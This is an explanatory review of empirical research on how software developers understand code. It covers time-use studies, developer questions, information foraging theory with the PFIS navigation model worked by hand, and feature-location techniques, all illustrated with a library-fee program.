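The two teams agree on how little time people spend editing, but their figures for comprehension are hard to compare. When a developer left Pharo to read an explanation on the web, Minelli and colleagues counted the time as spent outside the programming environment. Xia and colleagues counted web reading as comprehension, which made a large difference because their developers spent 27 per cent of their working time on comprehension in web browsers, compared with 20 per cent in programming environments and 10 per cent in documents. The browser figure includes some activities that few people would call program comprehension. In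 a sample of 3,000 pages that developers visited, 43 per cent related to searching for solutions, but 14 per cent related to managing the project or company, such as submitting a monthly report.

The teams also distinguished comprehension from navigation differently. Some researchers regard navigation as part of comprehension, and Xia and colleagues invite readers who agree to add the two together. The total is 82 per cent for their developers and 73 per cent for the Pharo users, which reverses the order of the two groups. The comprehension figure also depends on the minimum length of pause counted. It rose to 61 per cent when Xia and colleagues counted gaps of more than half a second, and fell to 53 per cent with a threshold of one and a half seconds.

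The 70 per cent figure also depends heavily on a few people. Three doctoral students supplied 86 per cent of the Pharo hours, while the seven professionals supplied about 19 hours. Minelli and colleagues weighted their average by the number of sessions, and one of the students recorded 407 of the 738 sessions. Without that student, the average drops to 64 per cent, which closes about half the gap between the two studies.

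Experience made the largest difference that Xia and colleagues found. Developers with less than three years' professional experience spent 66 per cent of their time on comprehension, those with three to five years 56 per cent, and those with more than five years 44 per cent. One senior developer who read the results disagreed, arguing that senior people review other people's code and design systems, and so have more to understand. People on projects in maintenance also spent more time on comprehension than people on new ones, about 63 per cent against 54. (The researchers give exactly the same pair of figures, to two decimal places, for projects in Java against projects in C#, although the groups are different, so one pair is probably a slip. The averages for the individual projects support both differences.)

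The main weakness of both studies is that nobody knows what developers did during the pauses. They may have been looking at their phones, and they may also have been thinking hard while typing. Minelli and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that such errors balance the useful reading that people did outside Pharo. Xia and colleagues had two developers review videos of their own work, and the developers' totals matched the software's to within a quarter of a percentage point. But the developers were classifying stretches of activity that the software had already identified, which made close agreement more likely.

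Xia and colleagues report that an earlier laboratory study by Amy Ko and her colleagues put understanding at about 35 per cent of developers' time. Its ten participants worked on set tasks, and the researchers classified their actions by watching screen recordings instead of timing pauses. So "58 per cent" is best read as the result for one group of developers under one definition of understanding. The evidence that developers spend far more time reading and thinking than typing is much stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

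Xia and colleagues also examined why someone spent more than twenty minutes on comprehension in each of 200 stretches of work. Missing or thin comments contributed to 46 per cent of them, repeated web searches to 42 per cent, missing or unclear documents to 40 per cent and meaningless names to 38 per cent. Five of the ten developers they interviewed also blamed unfamiliarity with the business that the program served, but the researchers didn't identify this cause in any of the 200 stretches. It would be hard to spot in a recording, where a viewer can see that five variables are named `br1` to `br5` but not that the developer reading them doesn't know what buying shares on margin means.

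### What developers ask, and whom

Sillito, Murphy and De Volder approached the subject through the questions that programmers ask while changing code. They sorted the questions by how much of the program an answer involves, and the library program can supply an example of each kind:

- Finding a place to start: which function works out the late fee?
- Exploring outwards from it: what calls `late_fee`?
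- Understanding several connected parts: how does scanning a returned book lead to a letter?
- Relating whole groups of parts to one another: what else will be affected if we store debts in pounds instead of pence?

An editor's search command can answer the first two questions in seconds. For the others, the programmer has to combine several partial answers.

LaToza and Myers (2010), in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, asked professional developers which questions they found hard to answer. Many concerned intent and rationale, that is, what the author wanted the code to do and why they did it that way. This fits one explanation Vans and her colleagues considered for why their engineers formed few hypotheses about the reasons behind code: people think it hopeless to look for them.

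Developers often get such answers from each other. In *Maintaining Mental Models* (2006), LaToza, Venolia and DeLine found that developers at Microsoft built detailed mental models of their code, seldom wrote them down, and interrupted colleagues to ask for what they lacked. Roehm and colleagues observed 28 developers for 45 minutes each in 2012 and found that they too preferred talking to people over reading documentation. Maalej and colleagues followed up in 2014 with a survey of 1,477 people about the kinds of knowledge developers need and how they share it.

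Asking a colleague is quick for the person who asks, but the colleague loses track of their own work. In Minelli and colleagues' recordings, sessions in which developers left the Pharo programming environment more often also contained more time spent on understanding (a correlation of 0.63). The researchers conclude that developers should not be interrupted, but the correlation doesn't support this, because they compared totals without adjusting for session length, and a longer session gives people both more time to think and more chances to leave.

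### Avoiding comprehension

Roehm and colleagues also reported that developers commonly try to avoid comprehension. Levy and Feitelson found the same wish when they interviewed 11 experienced developers, managers and architects about how people understand software. Many of the interviewees' answers described ways to get by without understanding it. Comprehension is hard work, and the interviewees doubted that the knowledge lasts. One said that when fifty people are changing a system, you have to learn what you need when you need it.

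Programmers can avoid reading code by trusting whoever wrote it. Interviewees choosing a package from outside their company looked at its popularity, its stars on GitHub (a code-sharing site where users mark projects they like) or who the developer was. One reasoned that he could trust widely used open-source code blindly and learn only how to call it, because so many people look at it. This is sensible for a package that thousands of others use in the same way, though they may all have trusted it because it was popular, without reading it.

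Developers can also rely on tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and check the result. They can change unfamiliar code, run the tests and, if they pass, assume that nothing else broke. One interviewee called this the "automation of understanding". Two others said it was not a recommended practice, although Levy and Feitelson point out that some well-known programming teachers promote it.

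However, a test of `late_fee` alone would miss the stolen-card fault. Tests record what the people who wrote them understood, and a newcomer can't easily tell how much they understood.

Levy and Feitelson surveyed 56 professionals about these findings, and they answered more cautiously than the interviewees had. On a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), their average response was only 0.34 to the statement "When fixing a defect, I learn the code only as much as needed" and −0.35 to the idea that an excellent developer can do without a good understanding of the complete system. Levy and Feitelson suggest that a survey collects first reactions, whereas interviewees had time to reconsider. People may also dislike admitting to a shortcut. Nobody in Koenemann and Robertson's experiment read the whole program, which supports the interview findings.

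### Four levels of understanding

Most interviewees distinguished black-box understanding (what code does) from white-box understanding (how it works). Some also described knowledge that fit neither category, and Levy and Feitelson added two levels to cover it.

| Level | What the person knows | Example from `late_fee` | When they need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | What the code does and how to call it | It takes a member and a number of days, and returns a fee | To use the code |
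| White box | How the code produces its result | The nine paths through the function | To change the code |
| Out of the box | How the code interacts with what surrounds and supports it | Each change to a debt sends a message to the server, so running it for 10,000 members is slow | To make the code faster or smaller |
| Unboxable | The assumptions and reasons behind the code | The author assumed that debt was the only reason to block anyone | To avoid creating new faults, and to meet requirements such as reliability |

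"Unboxable" means that a reader can't recover this knowledge from the code. Nothing in `late_fee` shows that line 17 is safe only while debt is the sole reason for a block. A newcomer has to find a document that explains it or ask the author. One interviewee, an open-source maintainer, said that parts of the code he works on can still be repaired although nobody now understands the philosophy behind them.

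Black-box understanding is enough only if the description of a function covers everything it does. The interviewees complained about side effects, which are changes a function makes outside itself. For example, someone who knows only that `late_fee` returns a fee might call it to show a member what they would owe if they returned a book today. The screen would display the right amount, but the call would also add it to the member's debt each time anyone looked.

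The interviewees used different sources for different amounts of code. Levy and Feitelson gave them six slips of paper, each naming an aid such as source code or design documents, and asked them to arrange the slips by importance. For a function, they ranked the source code and its comments highest. They favoured a design document for a package they had to maintain, and sample code for a package they were only thinking of using. Many distrusted documents, though, because people change the code and forget to update the documents. One interviewee's attitude to comments was to "respect them and suspect them". Some preferred to read the tests, which a team has to keep up to date if it runs them on every change.

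Levy and Feitelson also showed the interviewees the tests that researchers use to measure understanding. Most accepted practical ones, such as fixing a fault or explaining how a function works. They saw little point in rewriting code from memory or filling in a missing line, and one compared it to repeating things "like a parrot". This is a mild reason to doubt the memory experiments, because a test can measure understanding even if programmers see little point in it.

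### Structure and flows

When asked what it means to understand a system, many interviewees described its structure, meaning its parts, what each one is for and how they communicate. Levy and Feitelson concentrated on structure in their first account of the interviews, *Understanding Large-Scale Software* (2019). When they reread the transcripts, they decided they had neglected flows.

Respondents to the later survey rated the main flows and main components almost equally important (2.31 and 2.21). They also agreed that flows can be difficult to understand from the code alone (1.73). Levy and Feitelson count much of the knowledge of flows as unboxable because no single file contains a flow.

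Flows are hardest to follow when several run at the same time. Suppose a member who owes 100 pence returns two late books at two desks, and each fee is 50 pence. Two copies of `late_fee` start together. Both read the debt as 100 on line 12, add 50, and store 150 on line 18, but the member should owe 200. To see the fault, a reader has to know that two copies can run at once, a fact about the system that appears nowhere in the function.

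Even people who understand every part can therefore look for a problem in the wrong place. One interviewee described an object-tracking system that kept missing its performance target. The team eventually found that the camera's exposure control was adjusting badly to changes in light, so they had to improve that rather than the tracking.

### Whether understanding a system is a different activity

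Levy and Feitelson argue that understanding a system is a separate activity from understanding its code, because it means knowing the system's structure, its flows and the reasons for its design, all of which a person could learn with little or no code. Students, for instance, learn how operating systems share memory and processor time from textbooks that rarely show the source code. One interviewee, a professor who had also founded companies, claimed that a person can understand a system without knowing how to program.

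The interviewees also think that understanding a whole system takes a different aptitude. Where each developer looked after particular components, the interviewees most often estimated that about 20 per cent of a team understood the package or system well. In small teams of up to four people, the share could be over half. Levy and Feitelson mention another reason for these impressions, which is that companies confine many developers to a few modules. These developers may lack the opportunity to understand the system rather than the ability.

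In von Mayrhauser and Vans's integrated model, programmers use the same kinds of mental model to understand a module as they do a whole system, but in different proportions. Some of Levy and Feitelson's own evidence fits this view. Most interviewees said that understanding a system takes more than knowing its architecture, because low-level details can affect the whole. They recommended that newcomers start with an overview and then fix small faults, moving back and forth between the two. Survey respondents only weakly agreed (0.53) that one can understand a system without knowing much about the structure of its code. Levy and Feitelson also observe that developers work almost entirely from code, since design documents are often missing or out of date. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding a system is largely detached from its code.

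The disagreement may arise partly because the two pairs of researchers studied different things. Von Mayrhauser and Vans recorded what people did during a task, while Levy and Feitelson asked people what they thought understanding consisted of. People could acquire two different kinds of knowledge by the same process. Neither pair ran the test needed to settle the question, which is to test the same developers on single functions and on a whole system and see whether those who are good at one are usually good at the other.

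Levy and Feitelson acknowledge the limits of their sample. Ten of the 11 interviewees were men, and all came from a small set of companies in one country. The interviewer was an architect himself, which made conversation easier but may have influenced his questions. The survey is only a weak check on the interviews because the researchers recruited respondents through acquaintances, eight respondents had already been interviewed, and most of the statements respondents rated were the researchers' own conclusions.

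People also report their own habits unreliably, as Vans found with her questionnaire. One of Xia and colleagues' interviewees knew that he often searched the web but had never noticed that he spent more time on comprehension in the browser than in his programming environment.

### AI assistants

Xia and colleagues collected their data in 2016, before developers could ask an AI assistant to explain code. Their method would handle such conversations badly, because it would probably record typing a question as editing and reading the answer in a browser as comprehension, even if the answer was wrong.

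In 2025, Ko, Myers and colleagues looked back on their 2004 paper about programmers' move from the command line to integrated programming environments and from working offline to working online. They ended by discussing the unintended effects that language models might have on comprehension, but did not report a field study of those effects.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a field trial by the research organisation METR. Sixteen developers worked on large projects they already knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Screen recordings showed that when developers used AI, they spent less of their time searching, reading and writing code, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, and checking the AI's output. Tasks took longer with AI, although the developers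 believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

The tools have improved a lot since early 2025, so the effect on speed may no longer hold. The trial also measured time, not understanding, so it doesn't show whether people who check an AI's code come to know the system as well as people who read through it themselves.

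## Navigation records: predicting where a developer will look next

Recordings of working time show that developers read and look around far more than they type, but not how they choose what to open next. This choice matters a great deal in a large system because developers will never see most of the code. Programming environments can log every file and function a developer visits, so researchers can test a theory of how people choose by checking how well it predicts the next visit. Most have used information foraging theory, which grew out of research on how animals find food.

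### Information foraging

An animal that eats berries has to find a bush, eat from it and decide when to go on to the next. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, applied biologists' models of this behaviour to people looking for information. Information also comes in clusters, such as web pages, which the theory calls patches, and the prey is whatever the person wants to know. Pirolli and Card assume that people tend to behave in ways that gain them the most valuable information for the time it costs:

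R = G ÷ (T_B + T_W)

where R is the rate of gain, G is the value of the information obtained, T_B is the time spent getting from one patch to the next, and T_W is the time spent within patches.

The formula implies a best time to leave a patch if gains eventually slow as the forager stays, which *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* lists among biologists' usual assumptions. Suppose a developer who opens a function learns four useful facts in the first ten seconds, two in the next ten and one in the ten after that. How long they should stay depends on how long it takes to reach another function.

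| Time spent reading each function | Facts learned | Facts per minute if the next function is 20 seconds away | Facts per minute if it is 5 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 9 | 14.4 |
| 30 seconds | 7 | 8.4 | 12 |

A developer does best to read each function for 20 seconds when the next one takes 20 seconds to reach, but for only 10 seconds when it takes 5.

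Foragers also have to choose what to eat. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) describes the biologists' diet model, in which an animal ranks types of prey by the energy they yield per unit of handling time. Whether a type is worth eating depends on its own yield and on the supply of better types, but not on how common it is. This would explain why Koenemann and Robertson's programmers treated the written descriptions as a last resort. If reading the code answered their questions faster, more descriptions would not have changed their choice.

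Foragers usually have to choose a patch before they can see what is in it. They rely on information scent, the cues by which they judge how useful a patch will be. *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) defines the theory's terms for programming. It distinguishes the cue, which is on the screen, from the scent, which is the programmer's judgement of that cue.

| Term | Meaning for a programmer | Example from the library program |
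|---|---|---|
| Predator | The person looking for a fault | A developer |
| Prey | What they need to know to repair it | Why members get letters about fees they have paid |
| Patch | A place that may contain the answer | `late_fee`, or a page of documentation |
| Cue | A word or other sign that suggests what lies ahead | The name `send_letter` |
| Scent | How likely the developer thinks the cue is to lead to the prey | "Letters, that sounds right" |
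| Topology | The paths a developer can take through the code | Clicking on `send_letter` opens it |
| Enrichment | Rearranging the surroundings to make foraging easier | Keeping the two functions side by side |

Brooks's beacons are closely related to these cues, but beacons help a reader confirm what the code in front of them does, whereas cues help the reader decide whether to look at other code.

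### Searching, relating and collecting

Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006), in *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, recorded how developers made these choices in an unfamiliar program. They recruited 31 people and analysed the ten with the most Java experience, all of them students. The program, a drawing tool called Paint, had 503 lines in nine files and no comments or documentation. The developers had 70 minutes to fix three faults and add two features, such as a slider to set the thickness of a stroke. About every three minutes they were interrupted with a multiplication problem, to simulate interruptions by colleagues at work. On average they finished 3.4 of the five tasks, and one person finished all of them.

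Excluding interruptions, the developers in Ko and colleagues' study spent 35 per cent of their time, about 19 minutes each, on the mechanics of navigation, such as scrolling, hunting for the right file and getting back to code they had just left. This seems to be the 35 per cent that Xia and colleagues quote as the share of time spent on understanding. Other researchers treat the figure as typical of programmers' work, and *Find Unique Usages* (2020) gives a range of 35 to 50 per cent for developers in general. Ko and colleagues' figure comes from ten people and a small program. The low screen resolution also cut off the file names on the tabs, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger display might have removed some of the difficulty.

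They describe the work as a cycle of three activities. A developer searches for code that seems relevant, relates it to other code by following calls and other connections, and collects the pieces needed for the change. If the connections stop looking promising, the developer goes back to searching. In these terms, a developer using the as-needed strategy takes many short paths through the program, while a systematic reader takes longer and more consistent ones.

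Developers did worst at searching. They usually began a task by looking for a likely name in the code, and on average 88 per cent of their searches led to nothing they later used. Each developer spent about 25 minutes inspecting irrelevant code. In one task, the picture did not redraw properly when the user scrolled. Eight of the nine people who tried it resized the window, saw that the canvas was only partly painted and looked for a method with "paint" in its name. They found `paintComponent`, which was unrelated to the fault. In another task, half of the developers first opened the file `PencilPaint`, but they needed `PaintWindow`, which had a vaguer name.

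While relating pieces of code, the developers often went back to places they had just seen. These returns made up 27 per cent of their moves between directly connected pieces and 34 per cent of those between indirectly connected ones.

For the thickness slider, the developers seem to have treated about 33 lines as relevant. These would have fit on one screen, but no editor could show them together because they were scattered over several files. Developers kept track of the lines by leaving tabs open and scroll bars in place. They often lost these markers when they switched to another task, and then needed about a minute to find the lines again.

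### PFIS, worked out by hand

Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues (2008), in *Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers*, turned the theory into a program called PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent). They adapted it from an algorithm that predicts how people move around websites. PFIS takes a bug report and estimates how likely a programmer is to visit each part of the code.

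PFIS first lists every link, meaning every way to get from one place in the code to another with a single click. It then collects the words in and around each link, splitting compound names such as `getSafeXMLFeedURL`, and scores the link by how closely those words match the bug report. Rare words count for more, because a word's weight is its frequency in the text near the link multiplied by log(N ÷ n), where N is the number of such texts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears near every link therefore has a weight of zero.

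Next, PFIS divides each link's score by the total for all the links that leave the same place, giving the share of programmers it predicts will follow that link. It sets the activation of the starting place to 1 and spreads it along the links in these proportions, again and again, with

A(t) = α × PS × A(t − 1) + E

where A(t) is the list of activations after round t, PS is the table of shares and E is the list that marks the starting place. The number α allows for people who follow no link, and Lawrance and colleagues set it to 1.

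Suppose the bug report for the library program is "Member got a letter about a late fee she had already paid", and the developer starts at `return_book`, which calls three other functions. For simplicity, this example counts the words each link shares with the report and ignores their weights.

| Link | Code at the link | Words shared with the report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return_book` to `late_fee` | `late_fee(member, days_late)` | late, fee, member | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
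| `return_book` to `print_receipt` | `print_receipt(member, book)` | member | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| `return_book` to `mark_returned` | `mark_returned(book)` | none | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 |
| `late_fee` to `send_letter` | `send_letter(member, new_debt)` | letter, member | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |

In the first round, `return_book` passes 0.75 of its activation to `late_fee` and 0.25 to `print_receipt`, and E resets `return_book` to 1. In the second round, this repeats, and `late_fee` also passes its 0.75 to `send_letter`.

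| Function | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return_book` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `late_fee` | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| `print_receipt` | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| `mark_returned` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `send_letter` | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Further rounds change nothing in this small graph. Dividing each activation by the total of 2.75 gives `late_fee` and `send_letter` 27 per cent each, and `print_receipt` 9 per cent. Using the proper weights would favour `late_fee` even more, because "member" appears at three of the four links and so does little to distinguish them.

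PFIS gives `mark_returned` no weight because the function shares no words with the report. But if the fault is that `mark_returned` sometimes fails to record a return, so the program charges the member again the next day, PFIS predicts no visits to the function that needs fixing.

### How good the predictions are

Lawrance and colleagues tested PFIS on 12 professional programmers at IBM who were new to RSSOwl, a news feed reader with 80,520 lines in 193 Java classes. Each person worked on a bug that made headlines display special characters wrongly and on a request to add automatic removal of old news items. The researchers compared how often each person visited each class with the predictions of PFIS and simpler models. They also tried predicting each person's visits from the combined visits of the other 11. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 would mean that the prediction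 ranked the classes in the same order as the person's visits.

| Prediction based on | Fault | Missing software feature |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Links only | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Words and links (PFIS) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| The other programmers' visits | 0.33 | 0.21 |

These correlations are weak, but so is the one in the bottom row, because programmers given the same task went to different places. PFIS came fairly close to the combined record of the other programmers, and it predicted a person's visits better than a single colleague's record did on average. On the missing feature, though, the three models did not differ significantly.

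Predicting the moves from one class to another was harder. PFIS predicted 69 per cent of the pairs of classes that people moved between more than once when working on the fault, but only 32 per cent for the missing feature. Two people created new classes for the missing feature, and no model of the existing code could have included those classes. Many other moves took programmers back to a class they had just left, and PFIS did not allow for going back. Links alone predicted these moves about as well as PFIS did, so the words in the bug report seem to have helped to predict which classes people visited, but not the order of their visits.

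The 2013 paper used ten of the same programmers and ranked the possible destinations for each move. For the fault, PFIS ranked the true destination an average of 22 places higher than simple word matching did, but for the missing feature it ranked it 15 places lower. Lawrance and colleagues give an example cut-off for the fault at which PFIS's list contains the right destination 90 per cent of the time, along with about 20 per cent of the wrong ones. In RSSOwl that list would have nearly 40 classes, which is still a lot to read but much better than choosing among 193.

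A recency model is much simpler than any of these. It predicts that developers will return to the places they visited most recently, and it ignores words and links. Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues compared navigation models head to head in *Modeling Programmer Navigation* because researchers had compared only a few of them directly. Singh, Henley and colleagues repeated the study in *An empirical evaluation of models of programmer navigation* (2017) and found that recency was significantly more accurate than the other models they tested. Their accuracy figures correlated strongly with the original study's, but differed in several ways that they thought might come from the type of task or from how well people knew the code. The thesis behind the replication, Singh's *An Empirical Evaluation Of Predictive Models Of Programmer Navigation* (2015), used only ten participants and concluded,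 more pessimistically, that the earlier results did not generalise well.

The success of recency is unsurprising because the developers Ko and colleagues studied often went back to code they had just seen. A recency model would be useful in a tool that helps people return to their place. But it can never predict a first visit, which matters most to someone who doesn't yet know where the relevant code is. A single accuracy score for all moves doesn't separate first visits from returns.

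### Expected and actual value

Before each move, a developer has to estimate how useful a place will be and how much effort it will take to get there. *Foraging and Navigations, Fundamentally*, by Piorkowski and colleagues, studies these predictions. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), which applied foraging theory to people studying game-playing software, describes such estimates as often inaccurate. People base them on cues and on their experience of similar places, and either can mislead.

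Ko and colleagues recorded examples of both kinds of error. Developers expected `paintComponent` to be valuable, but it was useless to them. They also misjudged the effort of navigating. Opening a definition took one click, but it often added a tab they later had to search past or close, and finding the way back took about nine seconds. One developer used a search box that was set to stop at the end of the file, concluded that a name was not in the file, and spent six minutes looking elsewhere.

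Because of these errors, a model like PFIS, which predicts where programmers will go, may not show where they should go. A model that sent everyone to `paintComponent` would have correctly predicted where eight developers went, but it would not have helped any of them. In 2008 Lawrance and colleagues suggested that programming environments could highlight the links with the strongest scent. This would help when the names in the code are good, but misleading names could then take programmers to the wrong place faster. Lawrance and colleagues later suggested a tool that finds weak names and proposes better ones, which would address the cause of the problem.

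### What the theory leaves out

PFIS computes scent from words, so it gives every reader of a bug report the same scent. A developer who has worked on the library program for years may go straight to `mark_returned` because they remember it causing a similar complaint before. Lawrance and colleagues point out that their participants were new to RSSOwl, and that the results may not apply to people working on code they wrote or know well.

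PFIS also assumes that the developer's goal is the text of the bug report and stays the same throughout. *To fix or to learn?* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) asked about half of 11 people to fix a fault and the others to learn enough about it to help someone else fix it. The two groups chose different types of patches, looked for different information and succeeded with different tactics. Since both had the same fault, PFIS would have made the same prediction for both. A successor, PFIS2, allows for goals that change. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) tested it on programmers' everyday navigation over seven months and reports that it predicted navigation "remarkably well".

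Lawrance and colleagues argue that a theory of navigation does not need hypotheses, which are central to Brooks's theory. Their programmers talked about following scent roughly four times as often as they stated hypotheses. But the researchers counted a statement as a hypothesis only if it was clearly about where the fault lay or how to fix it. Vans and colleagues, using a wider definition, found 206 hypotheses among four engineers. A programmer who searches for "paint" because the canvas is half-painted has probably guessed at the cause, even without saying so. Lawrance and colleagues concede that people may find scent easier to put into words because it relates to something on the screen. Their stronger argument is the practical one that a tool can process the text of a bug report but has no access to a programmer's thoughts.

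PFIS doesn't test whether people maximise their rate of gain, either, because it treats every link as taking one click, never measures the value of what a programmer learns, and doesn't predict when they will leave a function. Its successes are therefore evidence that names and links guide navigation, but not that programmers make the best use of their time. Fleming, Scaffidi and colleagues (2013), in *An information foraging theory perspective on tools for debugging, refactoring, and reuse*, came closer to the formula by considering whether the theory's equations could explain why certain programming tools help. But it's hard to say how to measure G for a developer, because two functions that each reveal one fact may differ greatly in how much they help.

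### Asking an assistant instead of looking

A developer can now ask an AI assistant which function sends the letters, without opening any file. *Information Farming* (2026), which is not about code, argues that generative AI is changing how people look for information. An assistant that finds the right place at once reduces T_B in the foraging formula to a few seconds. If the theory is right, developers should then spend less time reading each function, as in the last column of the first table.

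Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had fifteen graduate students each make two additions to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, the first without the coding assistant Copilot and the second with it. The students answered questions about the code after each addition. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more of the automatic tests, but their comprehension scores did not improve significantly, even though they already knew the code a little by then, which would be expected to raise their scores. The students who understood the code better switched from writing code to viewing it 4.7 times as often as the others. Better students may just check more, so this doesn't show that going back to look causes understanding.

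Some designers of AI tools use the theory directly. *AI-Guided Exploration of Large-Scale Codebases* (Alebachew, 2025) describes a prototype, partly inspired by information foraging, in which a language model suggests paths through diagrams of a Java program. Alebachew had not yet tested it with users. AI assistants also make navigation records harder to interpret, since a developer may learn a good deal about `late_fee` from an explanation in a chat window without the log showing a visit to the function.

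## Feature location: finding the code behind a given behaviour

Feature location means finding the code that implements a given feature, which is a behaviour that a user can trigger or notice. Ko and colleagues recorded developers doing this, and most of their searches failed to find relevant code even though the program was very small. Researchers have built tools for feature location since the early 1990s.

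These tools usually aim to find a place to start. *Feature Location in Source Code*, a survey by Dit, Revelle and colleagues of 89 articles published up to early 2011, separates feature location from impact analysis, the later step of working out what else a change will affect. If the library wants to reword its letters, feature location ends when the programmer finds `send_letter`, and impact analysis starts from there.

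### The concept assignment problem

In 1993, Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, explained why this is hard to automate. Someone who understands an airline's program can say that it reserves a seat. The code that does so looks more like this:

```
if (seat = request(flight)) && available(seat) then reserve(seat, customer)
```

People need both descriptions to work on the program, and they need to know which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. Concept assignment is the task of discovering the human concepts in a program and matching them to the code that realises them. (Researchers who label the network features inside a neural network face a similar task.)

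A parser, the part of a translating program that works out the grammatical structure of code, can't do this. It treats names as arbitrary labels, so it finds the same structure in the line above as in this one:

```
if (a = f(b)) && g(a) then h(a, c)
```

The computer would do the same thing in both cases, but nothing in the second line suggests an aircraft. The same structure could be used to lend a library book or reserve a hotel room. Readers of the first line can tell it concerns an airline seat from the names and their knowledge of flying.

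A parser can recognise some concepts, such as sorting, searching and numerical integration, because they are defined almost entirely by the steps of their algorithms. Biggerstaff and colleagues contrast these with human concepts. The examples in this table refer to `prepare`, the function that sorts loans.

| | Concepts a parser can recognise | Human concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Sort a list in descending order | Put the latest books first so that librarians can chase them |
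| Evidence | Statements, and the flow of control and data between them | All of that, plus names, comments, which lines stand together and the conventions of the field |
| Reasoning | Deduction | Adding up clues until one is fairly sure |
| Result | One exact answer | Several descriptions that are about equally good |

Their example comes from a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs. Programmers use it to set breakpoints, places where the program should pause. One block of declarations in the debugger's code includes the names `brkpts`, `brkat` and `nbrkpts`. A reader who knows nothing about debuggers can still tell that these belong together, because the names are alike and blank lines surround the block. To work out what each one holds, the reader needs to know how debuggers work. A debugger saves the original instruction at the chosen place, puts an interrupting instruction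 there, and restores the original when the program stops. So it has to store the saved instructions (`brkpts`), their locations (`brkat`) and how many there are (`nbrkpts`).

Biggerstaff and colleagues built an experimental assistant, DM-TAO, that weighed such clues using a hand-made model of one subject, multi-tasking window systems. They tested it on about 600 lines of code containing 27 important concepts, only 20 of which were in its model. It recognised 20 and reported three that were not there. It could do well on concepts already in its model, at least on a small sample from the subject it was built for, but people had to supply those concepts first. The researchers thought that useful parts of concept assignment could be automated, but probably never all of it.

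### Running the program with and without the behaviour

Dynamic methods find a feature's code by running the program instead of interpreting its text. In software reconnaissance, which Wilde and Scully described in 1995, a developer runs some scenarios that trigger the feature and others that don't, while a tool records which functions run. The functions that run only in the first set are candidates for the feature's code.

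Suppose a developer wants to find the code that sends letters to library members who owe too much. In one scenario, a twelve-year-old who owes 970 pence returns a book ten days late, which triggers a letter. Two other scenarios trigger no letter because one book is returned on time and the other is returned a day late by a child with no debt.

| Function | Late, large debt (letter) | On time | Late, no debt |
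|---|---|---|---|
| `return_book` | ran | ran | ran |
| `mark_returned` | ran | ran | ran |
| `late_fee` | ran | ran | ran |
| `print_receipt` | ran | ran | ran |
| `send_letter` | ran | – | – |
| `find_address` | ran | – | – |

Removing every function that also ran when no letter was sent leaves `send_letter` and `find_address`. Both belong to the feature, but the result omits `late_fee`, which decides whether to send a letter, because it ran every time.

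Wong and colleagues' later method compares individual statements instead of functions, and its results depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. When the girl gets her letter, the computer executes lines 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 19 of `late_fee`. The book returned on time uses only lines 3 and 4, so subtracting those leaves ten lines. Subtracting the lines used for the child with no debt as well leaves only 14 and 15, which block the member and send the letter. If the member with no debt were an adult, line 6 would also remain, although the children's rate has nothing to do with letters.

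Even the best result leaves out line 13, because the computer executes that line whether or not it sends a letter. Line 13 compares the debt with 1,000, so it is the line to change if the library raises the limit. Wilde and Casey noticed something similar when they applied the method to industrial software. According to Dit and colleagues, Wilde and Casey's tool never marked more than 13 functions for one feature, and it seemed to find code near the relevant parts.

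The method cannot find the code for behaviour that is always present, since no scenario leaves it out. Recording also slows a program down, which matters when timing affects what the program does. Edwards and colleagues tested the usual recording tools on the Apache web server and found that they added between 7 and more than 2,000 per cent to the running time. Their own tool, which recorded at fewer points, added 1 per cent.

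### Ranking code by its words

The simplest textual method is a search for a word, often with a tool called grep, which lists every line that contains it. Marcus, Sergeyev and colleagues (2004), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Concept Location in Source Code*, replaced this with a ranked list like that of a web search engine. Their tool does the following:

1. It extracts the names and comments from the code and splits compound names, so that `late_fee` also counts as "late" and "fee".
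2. It divides the program into pieces, mostly one per function.
3. It represents each piece as a list of numbers, based on how often each word occurs in it.
4. It treats the developer's query in the same way and ranks the pieces by how similar their numbers are to the query's.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. It is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The simplified example below uses only three words, and its query, "late letter", is 1, 0, 1.

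| Function | late | fee | letter | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `late_fee` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 ÷ (√2 × √9) = 0.71 |
| `send_letter` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 ÷ (√2 × √5) = 0.63 |
| `print_receipt` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who searches for "overdue reminder" will find nothing if neither word occurs in the code. Marcus and colleagues addressed this with latent semantic indexing, which compresses the table of word counts so that words from similar contexts end up with similar numbers. In the code of Mosaic, an early web browser, they found that the words closest to "font" included "helvetica", "schoolbook" and "medium".

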